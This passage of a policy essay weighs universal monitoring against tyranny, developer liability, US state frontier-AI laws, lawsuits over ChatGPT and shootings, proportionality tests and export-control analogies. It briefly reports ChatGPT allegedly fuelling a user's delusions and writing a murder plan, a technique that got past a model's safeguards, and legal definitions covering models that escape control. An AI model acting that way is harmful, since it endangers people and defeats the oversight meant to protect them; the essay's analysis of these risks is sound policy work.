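| Yearly chance of an attack | Share prevented | Added yearly chance of tyranny | Monitoring fails if tyranny is worse than the attack by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.05 points | 1.8 times |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 points | 1 time (equally bad) |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.01 points | 9 times |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05 points | 18 times |
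| 0.01% | 90% | 0.05 points | 0.18 times |

If Ćirković is right that oppression radicalises people, and monitoring doubled the number of attackers, the share prevented in the first row would fall to 80% and the threshold to 1.6. The inequality also leaves out the spending, lost privacy and wrongful arrests that monitoring would bring every year even if neither disaster happened. Including them would make it harder for monitoring to satisfy the inequality.

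Nobody knows any of these inputs. The absence of a successful mass attack in the past 30 years is consistent with a yearly risk of several per cent or almost none. The added chance of tyranny is no easier to measure. If 50 democracies adopted universal monitoring and it raised each one's yearly risk of dictatorship by 0.05 percentage points, it would take 40 years, on average, for one extra dictatorship to appear, and people still couldn't be sure that monitoring had caused it.

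History so far gives more reason to fear governments than small groups. Twentieth-century dictatorships killed tens of millions of their own people, while the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed dozens. But advocates of monitoring argue that technology may give small groups the destructive power of states, and past death tolls cannot rule that out.

The most important input may be how long the tyranny would last. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling in any given year would last 50 years on average. If AI made its police more loyal and its opponents easier to find, and the chance fell to 0.1%, the dictatorship would last 1,000 years on average. If twice the duration is twice as bad, *T* becomes 20 times larger, which outweighs everything in the table's first row. Survivors of an epidemic that killed a fifth of humanity could rebuild and change their minds about how to govern themselves, but people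 under a permanent tyranny could not. The comparison reverses if the attack would kill everyone, since extinction is permanent too.

Monitoring works best against the worst attacks if it covers the whole world, but a worldwide tyranny would be the hardest to end because people would have no other country to flee to. East Germans could watch West German television, and many eventually fled through Hungary. Bostrom himself warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, with no outside rival to show people a better way of living.

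### When an attack brings emergency rule

People who favour monitoring can reply that unchecked misuse also leads to tyranny. On the night of February 27, 1933, a fire destroyed much of the German parliament building. The police arrested a young Dutchman at the scene, and historians still dispute whether he acted alone. The next day, Hitler's government issued a decree suspending freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The decree stayed in force until 1945. The fire gave the Nazis an excuse for it, though they were already in government and might well have found another.

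If a third of catastrophic attacks would lead to tyranny, monitoring would prevent 0.03 points of tyranny risk a year by preventing attacks. It would then add a net 0.02 points instead of 0.05, and the threshold in the first row would rise from 1.8 to 4.5. If more than about 56% of attacks led to tyranny, monitoring would make tyranny less likely overall, and people who fear despots would have a reason to support it.

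Even small attacks can have this effect. The Reichstag fire killed nobody, and the attacks of September 11 killed about 3,000 people, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A free society therefore has a reason to prevent even misuse that it could easily survive, since its frightened reaction might do more damage than the attack.

The reply supports preventing attacks more than it supports monitoring everyone. DNA screening, repaired software and clean indoor air also make emergency rule less likely, and they would be of little use to a future despot. Suppose a set of such measures prevented only half of the catastrophic risk but added 0.001 points to the yearly chance of tyranny. Tyranny would have to be 50 times as bad as the attack for those measures to fail the test, compared with 1.8 times for monitoring. Monitoring would still prevent more attacks, so someone who thinks civilization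 can't survive even one might choose it. But they would need good evidence that the milder measures would leave such an attack likely.

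## Who is responsible when AI is misused

A society that doesn't monitor everyone has to rely on holding people responsible for what they do. Other people tolerate your freedom partly because you bear the consequences of using it. If you lend a neighbour your car, you don't need to know where they are going, because they will pay for any damage. If drivers never had to pay, fewer people would lend their cars, and those who did might insist on coming along. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that liberty and responsibility are inseparable.

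If the law made you pay for everything your neighbour hit while driving your car, you would have good reason to refuse to lend it or to fit a tracker. An AI developer that had to pay for everything its users did would likewise have reason to refuse more requests and read more conversations. Holding people responsible for their own acts therefore supports their freedom, which tends to shrink when suppliers are held responsible for what their customers do.

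### The user's choice and the maker's share

The traditional view puts nearly all the blame on the user. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), explained that when someone freely and knowingly exploits a situation to do harm, the law usually doesn't trace the harm back to whoever created the situation. If a burglar uses a ladder you left out to climb into a neighbour's bedroom, normally only the burglar is responsible for the theft. Without this rule, anyone who sold, lent or taught anything would have to worry about every later use of it.

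The rule is weaker if the choice was not fully free. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that her choice was an independent cause, because ChatGPT helped bring it about.

Another person's free choice to do wrong also doesn't excuse someone who had a duty to guard against it. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole a diamond bracelet. The court made the decorator pay for the loss because locking the door was meant to keep thieves out.

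New York's legislators tried to define when an AI developer is in a similar position. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted as the developer's doing only if:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
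- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm with a different design, better security or other safety measures.

The legislature has since replaced this text. The old test suits common crimes such as fraud, but the word "probable" sets the bar too high for catastrophes. A developer whose model had a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people could argue that the killing was never probable.

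A formula from the American judge Learned Hand handles rare disasters better. In 1947 he proposed that someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points is worth $20 million a year, so a developer who could run it for $5 million a year should do so.

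*B* should also include the burden on honest users. If the safeguard wrongly blocked 10 million requests a year, and each cost the user $2 in lost time, users would bear $20 million on top of the developer's $5 million. At $25 million the safeguard would no longer be worth having, but a developer that counted only its own $5 million would still impose it.

### From a knife shop to an open-weight model

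A shop that sells thousands of kitchen knives can foresee that a customer might one day stab somebody. But it can't tell which customer, and it could prevent the stabbing only by refusing to sell knives to anyone. The shop deserves no blame unless a customer gives it reason to be suspicious, for example by threatening someone in the shop.

In 2009 a Milwaukee gun shop, Badger Guns, sold a pistol to a man who was buying it for an 18-year-old too young to buy one legally. The teenager later shot two police officers in the face. In 2015 a jury found that the shop had ignored signs of an illegal purchase and awarded the officers nearly $6 million. Federal law protects American gun sellers from most lawsuits over their customers' crimes, but not if they sell to someone they should have known was dangerous. This duty barely affects other customers, because the dealer only has to refuse the one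 suspicious sale.

Someone who publishes a pathogen's genome can't watch for suspicious readers or take the information back, so they have to weigh the risk of misuse before publishing. In January 2020 scientists released the genome of the virus that causes covid, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The virus was already spreading, so secrecy would have greatly delayed the response while preventing little harm. The case for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, as scientists did in 2005, was weaker because that virus no longer circulated and they could have shared the sequence only with selected laboratories. Their work helped others understand deadly influenza, but if somebody rebuilt the virus from the published sequence, those who published it would deserve some of the blame.

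The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as the publisher, except that a general-purpose model has far more harmless uses than a genome, so the public loses more if it is withheld. Before release, the developer can also retrain the model to stop refusing, as an attacker would, and test what it can then do. If the altered model only writes better fraudulent emails, the developer is not much more to blame for misuse than the knife shop. If it can reliably guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, releasing it would be reckless, even though the eventual attacker would be more to blame. Anyone who removes the refusals and republishes the model is also partly responsible.

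Users accept a company's terms and get something in return, and the company makes money, but the people who would die in such an epidemic never agreed to the release. Protecting them is the state's job, although courts disagree about how far the law requires it. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution generally does not require officials to protect people from private violence. Since 1998 the European Court of Human Rights has required authorities to take reasonable steps when they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. Neither rule does much to protect the public from an unknown attacker with a downloaded model, so in practice that protection has to come from legislators.

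### Jonas and the worst forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that responsibility grows with power. His model in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) was a parent with a newborn baby. The parent owes the baby care because the baby's life is in the parent's hands, and not because of any agreement between them. His argument about technology runs roughly as follows:

1. Traditional ethics mostly concerned acts whose effects were close at hand, such as lying to a neighbour.
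2. Modern technology lets people change the conditions of life for everyone, including people not yet born.
3. People's ability to predict these effects has fallen behind their power to cause them.
4. You may gamble with what is yours, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.
5. So when forecasts conflict and the stakes are that high, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

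Jonas held that a leader may take an enormous risk only to avert a catastrophe, not merely to make life better. On this view, a company that trains a very powerful model has a much heavier duty than someone who asks it a question. The company should not release a model that might enable an engineered pandemic just because the model would also make people richer.

The usual objection is that refusing a technology can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began closing its nuclear power stations early and replaced them mostly with fossil fuels. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. A government that blocked a powerful AI model might similarly miss out on a vaccine that the model would have helped to find.

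Suppose releasing a model adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 100 million people, an expected loss of 10,000 lives. If the model would also save 50,000 lives through better medicine, counting expected lives favours release, but Jonas's rule forbids it. Now suppose the model would also cut the chance of an equally deadly natural epidemic by two in 10,000. Both choices then risk catastrophe, and withholding the model carries the greater risk, so Jonas's exception seems to allow release.

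Jonas's rule is therefore most useful where only one choice could lead to disaster. Refusing to help strangers make viruses more contagious is a good example, since it prevents some research but is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The rule gives no clear answer about universal monitoring, where the worst forecast is an engineered plague without it and a permanent tyranny with it. Jonas considered whether an autocracy might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices he thought necessary, but his own rule gives good reason to reject that idea.

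### Liability, insurance and prior restriction

Liability lets developers and users decide what to do but makes them pay if their decision causes harm. It usually preserves more freedom than limiting in advance what they may do, because officials don't have to predict every use of a model, and a developer can try something unusual if it is willing to bear the risk.

Making developers liable for misuse can feel much like censorship to users. Suppose that answering a certain kind of chemistry question would cost a developer $2 million a year in expected damages. Honest users gain $20 million a year from the answers but would cancel only $1 million in subscriptions without them. The developer saves $1 million by refusing to answer, even though society loses $18 million. Courts make companies pay for harm they failed to prevent, but rarely for withholding a useful answer. Holding only careless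 developers liable reduces this problem, since a company that has taken reasonable precautions can then afford to answer.

Liability also gives a company too little incentive to prevent damage that exceeds everything it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets, and its model creates a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that removed the risk would cost $200 million a year. It would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage a year but reduce the company's expected liability by at most $50 million, so liability alone would not make the safeguard worth buying.

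| Who pays | Most they could pay | Expected payment a year | Is the $200 million safeguard worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $50 billion | $50 million | No |
| The company, with $100 billion of compulsory insurance | $150 billion | $150 million | No |
| Everyone who suffers the damage | $1 trillion | $1 billion | Yes |

Compulsory insurance for AI developers would guarantee victims some money, as car insurance does, and give insurers a reason to charge careless developers more. It would not be enough for misuse that caused $100 billion of damage, and insurers might not sell that much cover for a risk that nobody can measure. American nuclear power stations, which have had compulsory cover since 1957, share a pool of roughly $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥21.5 trillion (around $190 billion), and it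 had already taken control of the plant's operator to keep the company from collapsing.

Insurance can restrict users as well. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer that doesn't check users' identities or store their conversations. Since the developer could not operate without cover, the insurer's terms would work like licence conditions that no legislature had approved. Requiring cover from individuals who run open-weight models at home would be worse for privacy, because the government would first have to identify them.

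The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could add punitive damages when an AI system caused modest harm but might easily have caused a disaster. The company would then pay for part of the larger risk while it still had money. This addresses the judgment-proof problem, but only if smaller accidents come before the catastrophe. If the first serious misuse is the worst one, only a restriction already in place can prevent it.

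### What the three state laws require

American states have so far done little of either. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks. California went first, after its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). The Illinois governor signed that state's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

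The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model;
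- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models;
- give staff who work on safety an anonymous way to report dangers.

All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents and may not punish safety staff for disclosing serious dangers. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

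The other two laws are very similar, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The table shows the main differences. The Illinois penalties and reporting deadline come from the engrossed bill, an official version that predates the final text.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
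| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

None of these laws places a duty on ordinary users. New York's law also exempts companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Users are still subject to criminal law, lawsuits from people they injure, and any terms they accepted from the company.

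The laws also help users a little. With each new model, developers must publish any general restrictions on its use and a way for people to contact the company. This should make it harder for developers to limit a model secretly, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, but it doesn't give anyone a right to appeal a refusal.

The duties on developers are light. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a company must only follow a plan it wrote itself. New York's original Act would have gone further by barring large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how legislators cut the penalties. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety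 and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not contain the ban on release.

The laws also cover only extreme cases. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A hospital ransomware attack in which a criminal closely directs the model would probably fall outside this definition, however much it cost. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with about 35 people dead or injured, would probably fall outside it too.

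Victims of smaller crimes therefore have to rely on older law. Only state officials can seek penalties under the three Acts, but the Acts leave other legal remedies intact. The New York version also lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would weaken victims' other remedies for the largest disasters. As introduced in February, it would protect a developer that published its safety documents from liability for critical harms unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A company that was merely careless would then owe the victims nothing, so it would have much less financial reason to be careful.

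### Lawsuits over what users did

By early September, OpenAI was facing more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). The largest group concerns the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, for which Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. British Columbia has also sued (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Teachers, students and a principal allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

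The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. Aiding and abetting will be much harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a company does not aid terrorists merely by letting them use a service that is open to everyone, because aiding requires conscious and culpable participation. Negligence requires only that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care and failed to meet it.

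OpenAI denies that it had such a duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes the company's argument that it isn't like a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The company also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Other institutions may well share the responsibility, but their failures would not remove OpenAI's share of it.

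In documents made public in December, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but also that OpenAI had far more warning about this customer than a knife seller normally gets, which puts it closer to the gun dealer. According to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI also said that the attacker disliked a newer, more cautious version, talked about switching to another AI tool, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If so, stricter safeguards at one company may simply have sent a dangerous user to another.

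Lawsuits can also expose private conversations. OpenAI tried to keep the attacker's chats sealed, partly on privacy grounds, but a federal judge ordered their release with most redactions removed (The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026)). The public can now judge the company's conduct, but other users have learned that a court may make their chats public too.

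Other cases concern the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This is a better defence than it has in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff had read the conversations and banned the account. The widow of a man killed in the Florida attack argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

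An older case gives her some support. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland using instructions from *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a claim of aiding and abetting. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI does not concede any such intent, and it trains ChatGPT to refuse these requests.

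The Tumbler Ridge judge may have to decide how much a company's own monitoring adds to its responsibility. If OpenAI owes a duty only because its staff read the conversations, other companies could avoid one by not reading any. American courts created a similar incentive in the 1990s, when they treated CompuServe, which did not screen its users' posts, as a mere distributor, but treated its rival Prodigy, which did some screening, as a publisher that could be liable for them. Congress changed the rule in 1996, partly so that companies would not be punished for screening posts. A duty to take reasonable precautions, whether or not a company's staff had read the conversations, would avoid rewarding ignorance, but it would also push every company towards monitoring its users.

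## How to judge whether a restriction is justified

A duty to take reasonable precautions helps only if people can tell which precautions are reasonable. Nobody can avoid putting others at some risk. Driving to work slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and heating a house with coal adds a little to the neighbours' risk of disease. If everyone had a strict right not to be put at any risk, anyone could veto nearly everything other people do. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004).

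### When people may expose others to risk

The simplest rule is to choose whatever minimises expected harm. Hansson tests this rule with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the manager releases the gas, so under this rule the manager should send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to make one person bear nearly all the danger. Minimising expected harm could also justify Bostrom's imagined policy of imprisoning about 99 harmless people for every real plotter who might destroy a city.

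The method is also less convincing for rare disasters. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Chance doesn't even out for a single event such as an engineered epidemic, so the actual number of deaths could be far from the expected number.

A rights theorist could instead let people impose risks up to a fixed probability. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. An AI company whose model gives everyone on Earth a one-in-two-million yearly chance of dying in an engineered epidemic stays within the limit, yet it causes 4,000 expected deaths a year. Twenty such companies would each stay within the limit but together cause 80,000.

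It is also hard to justify setting the limit at one point rather than another. The American philosopher Robert Nozick observed in 1974 that people who think stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights have no principled place to draw such a line. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the problem "seems fatal" to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

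Another answer Nozick considered is to allow a risky act if the person who does it compensates anyone it injures, but nobody can compensate the dead. He also proposed that society may forbid an act that only might harm others, provided that the people who become safer compensate those they restrict for the disadvantage. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If other people want that driver off the road, they should help with the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, because that, unlike driving, isn't a normal part of life.

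A biologist whom a model refuses to help is in some ways like the driver, and vetted access to a less restricted model could compensate the biologist as the taxi compensates the driver. But Nozick admitted that his principle depends on how people describe the activity. The biologist's work is uncommon if described as "making a virus more contagious", but common if described as "doing research". Nozick also expected compensation to prevent bans that cost more than they were worth, because nobody would pay for them, but people in danger may be too poor to pay for a ban that would save their lives.

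Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when society may override it. You may drive near me partly because I may drive near you. The exchange can also be indirect, as when one factory endangers you to make something you never buy while another endangers strangers to make something you use. But a society could exploit this reasoning by giving all the dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside it. Hansson therefore concludes that society may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

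By this standard, a company can't justify releasing a dangerous model just by showing that its total benefits exceed its total harm. A farmer who never receives any medicine that AI helps discover still shares the danger of an epidemic. Applied strictly, though, Hansson's rule brings back the veto, because among 8 billion people somebody will lose from almost any arrangement. He calls it a preliminary proposal, and it is more useful for deciding how to share burdens than as a condition that every risk must meet. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) also considers the rights of people who impose risks, so both the person who wants to use a powerful model and the neighbour it might endanger have claims to consider.

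### Four questions about any restriction

Many courts weigh such claims with a test called proportionality. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out the version that the British judge Lord Reed adapted from a Canadian case. In plain words:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure help to achieve that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve it nearly as well?
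4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people it restricts?

In *R v Oakes* (1986), police had found a man with a small amount of hashish oil. The law presumed that anyone who possessed an illegal drug meant to sell it, unless they proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the presumption because possessing a small amount is weak evidence that someone is a dealer. A developer makes a similar mistake by treating every request for an exploit as an attack.

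Lord Reed's version comes from a case about Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial firms to stop dealing with the bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court set the order aside in 2013. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that the danger was inherent in international banking and that comparable Iranian banks had kept their access to the market. Lord Reed would have upheld the order, so judges can ask the same questions and still reach different conclusions.

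The American government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a similar weakness if other companies' models had the same ability, as Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The UK Supreme Court was more lenient toward the government in 2025, when it upheld sanctions that froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, because of his links to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich. REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Ruling Affirms Government's Sanctions Regime* explains that the court saw no less intrusive way to get the same effect, and that licences for exceptions eased the burden somewhat. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the majority thought a vital national aim could justify measures that serve it less directly. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, called the treatment of Shvidler "Orwellian" and said that judges abdicate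 their responsibility if they defer to the government's view that it has struck a fair balance.

His warning matters for AI because preventing an engineered epidemic is so vital that officials could use it to justify almost any restriction. Courts could accept a lower probability of harm when the potential harm is greater, but still require the government to show its evidence.

Hansson gives an example of why people may reasonably act before they have proof. Suppose you check a revolver carefully and say you know it is empty. If somebody then points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger, you can sensibly refuse. A legislator may likewise restrict a model that might help someone start an epidemic, even without proof that it would. But restrictions can also harm people by taking away their work or privacy, so more severe restrictions should require stronger evidence.

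### Notice, appeal, review and an expiry date

Even a well-designed restriction will sometimes affect the wrong person or outlast its purpose. Four safeguards reduce these errors. People should know that they have been restricted and why, be able to appeal, have someone independent review their case, and know when the restriction will end.

The June order provided little of this. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern. Officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company facing a ban would want that, but its customers should too, because they had no way to judge whether they were losing the model for a good reason.

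The government did get some improvements. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that the government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 before lifting the whole order, so it was able to use a narrower measure. Under the final terms, as described in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised to search for weaknesses itself and to work on standards for later models. It also promised to tell the government when it found people using its models maliciously, though the users it might report had no say in this.

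Officials sometimes have to act before anyone can hold a hearing. In such emergencies, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason. Under a similar rule, the June 12 order would have lapsed on June 26 unless the government had persuaded a judge to extend it.

If a restriction has an expiry date, its supporters have to defend it again to keep it, though a bad restriction may still be renewed. Congress set an expiry date of 2005 for the section of the Patriot Act that the government later used to collect telephone records. It renewed the section several times, narrowed it in 2015, and let it lapse in 2020. Expiry dates are even more useful for restrictions on AI, because a restriction may protect very little once people can download a model with the same abilities.

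Appeals are affordable too. If 10,000 users a month appealed against a refusal or a ban, and each appeal took a reviewer ten minutes, about ten full-time staff could handle them. Explaining decisions is harder, because a detailed explanation can teach an attacker how to get around a safeguard. A company can usually name the forbidden subject without revealing exactly what triggered the block. If it has to keep a restriction secret, an outside reviewer should at least know about it.

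### Encryption and plutonium

Governments have tried to keep dangerous technology from the wrong people before. In the early 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT* describes the Clipper Chip, which the government proposed in 1993 to encrypt people's communications while giving officials a way to read them.

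Companies often sold a weaker version abroad, with a 40-bit key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher with about 120 workstations broke one in eight days. The 128-bit key in the version sold to Americans has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

The controls failed mainly because anyone could copy the software. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its code as a book, which they could legally export. Volunteers abroad then scanned it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Honest people also needed encryption to shop and bank online. The government gave up most of the controls around the end of the decade. The cr.yp.to blog (2024) quotes a talk in which Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, dates the change to 1999.

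The export controls, which were meant to hinder America's enemies, delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, but they also did lasting damage to Americans' own security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak keys left over from the export rules.

Controls on nuclear material have lasted much longer. Since 1954 American companies have been able to use the material under licence, and international inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert it to build them. The controls have not stopped every determined state. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and North Korea went on to build a bomb. But no private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

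Secrecy about bomb design has been much less effective. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory hired three young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years. The world was still protected because a design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which can't be copied like information.

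Nuclear licensing is also a fairly good example of Hansson's exchange. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with peaceful nuclear power, although five countries kept their weapons under the same treaty. Licensing also restricts the public very little. Many homes have a smoke detector that contains a tiny amount of radioactive americium, and the owners don't need a licence.

AI has some features of both technologies.

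| | Can people copy it easily? | Can inspectors find it? | Who needs it for honest purposes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Yes | Hardly ever | Almost everyone |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | No | Usually | A few power companies and laboratories |
| A published AI model | Yes | Hardly ever | Potentially almost everyone |
| A large cluster of AI chips | No | Often, from its size and power use | Mostly large companies |
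| Synthetic DNA | Only with laboratory equipment | Often, when someone orders it | Laboratories |

A published model is much more like encryption than plutonium. Training a new one is more like making plutonium, because it takes a large, expensive facility. But developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall sharply every year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that American chip controls limited Chinese companies' computing power but didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive open-weight model.

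Other export controls have had similar trouble. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Lewis, in *H200*, argues that export controls can raise an opponent's costs but rarely deny it much. The few successes he mentions, such as controls on designs for military jet engine parts, protected know-how as well as products. Some skills are hard to copy even when information isn't, which may also slow a beginner in a biology laboratory.

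Controls on DNA and large chip clusters are more likely to last than controls on published models. Restrictions on AI help with biology may last longer than those on help with hacking, because a biological attacker still needs physical materials and practical skill.

### Refusing detailed help with pathogens

Suppose a law required AI companies to refuse step-by-step help with making or altering any virus on a short, public list. Users could still get explanations of how those viruses spread, and vetted laboratories could apply for full access.

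The rule's aim is as important as any. The rule also fits both grounds on which Mills would allow guardrails, since it could prevent accidents and deliberate attacks.

It is less certain that the rule would work. The 2025 laboratory trial found that AI made no significant difference to beginners, but newer models are more capable, and experts seem to gain more from them. An attacker might also use a downloaded model. The rule would therefore prevent only some attacks, but that could be enough to justify it when the danger is this large.

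Suppose a rule limiting AI help with virology cut the yearly chance of an epidemic that killed 10 million people by one in 100,000, saving 100 expected lives a year. If 5,000 virologists each lost 50 hours a year to refusals and paperwork, at $100 an hour, the rule would cost $25 million a year, or $250,000 for each life saved. American transport officials value preventing a death at more than $13 million. But if the rule also delayed medical research that would have saved more than 100 lives a year, it would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented.

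A narrower rule than the one Anthropic used at Fable 5's launch is clearly possible, since the company soon relaxed it. A short list with vetted access is much harder to improve on, but the vetting should be free and quick, because virologists would bear nearly all the burden of protecting everyone else.

The facts that matter most are how much current models help attackers, whether attackers have an equally good substitute, and how much honest research the rule would delay. A liberal could accept the rule but would want it to expire if new trials kept finding that models added little danger. A precautionary reader would keep it anyway, because the trials could have missed a danger. They would disagree more sharply about open-weight models. A ban on publishing any model with these abilities would make the rule much more effective, but everyone would lose the model's harmless uses. The liberal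 would want strong evidence before accepting such a ban, while the precautionary reader might think a plausible danger was enough.

### Identity checks for advanced hacking tools

Suppose companies had to check the identity of anyone who used a model to write working exploits. Preventing serious cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, and the check would help because criminals who could be traced would be more likely to hesitate.

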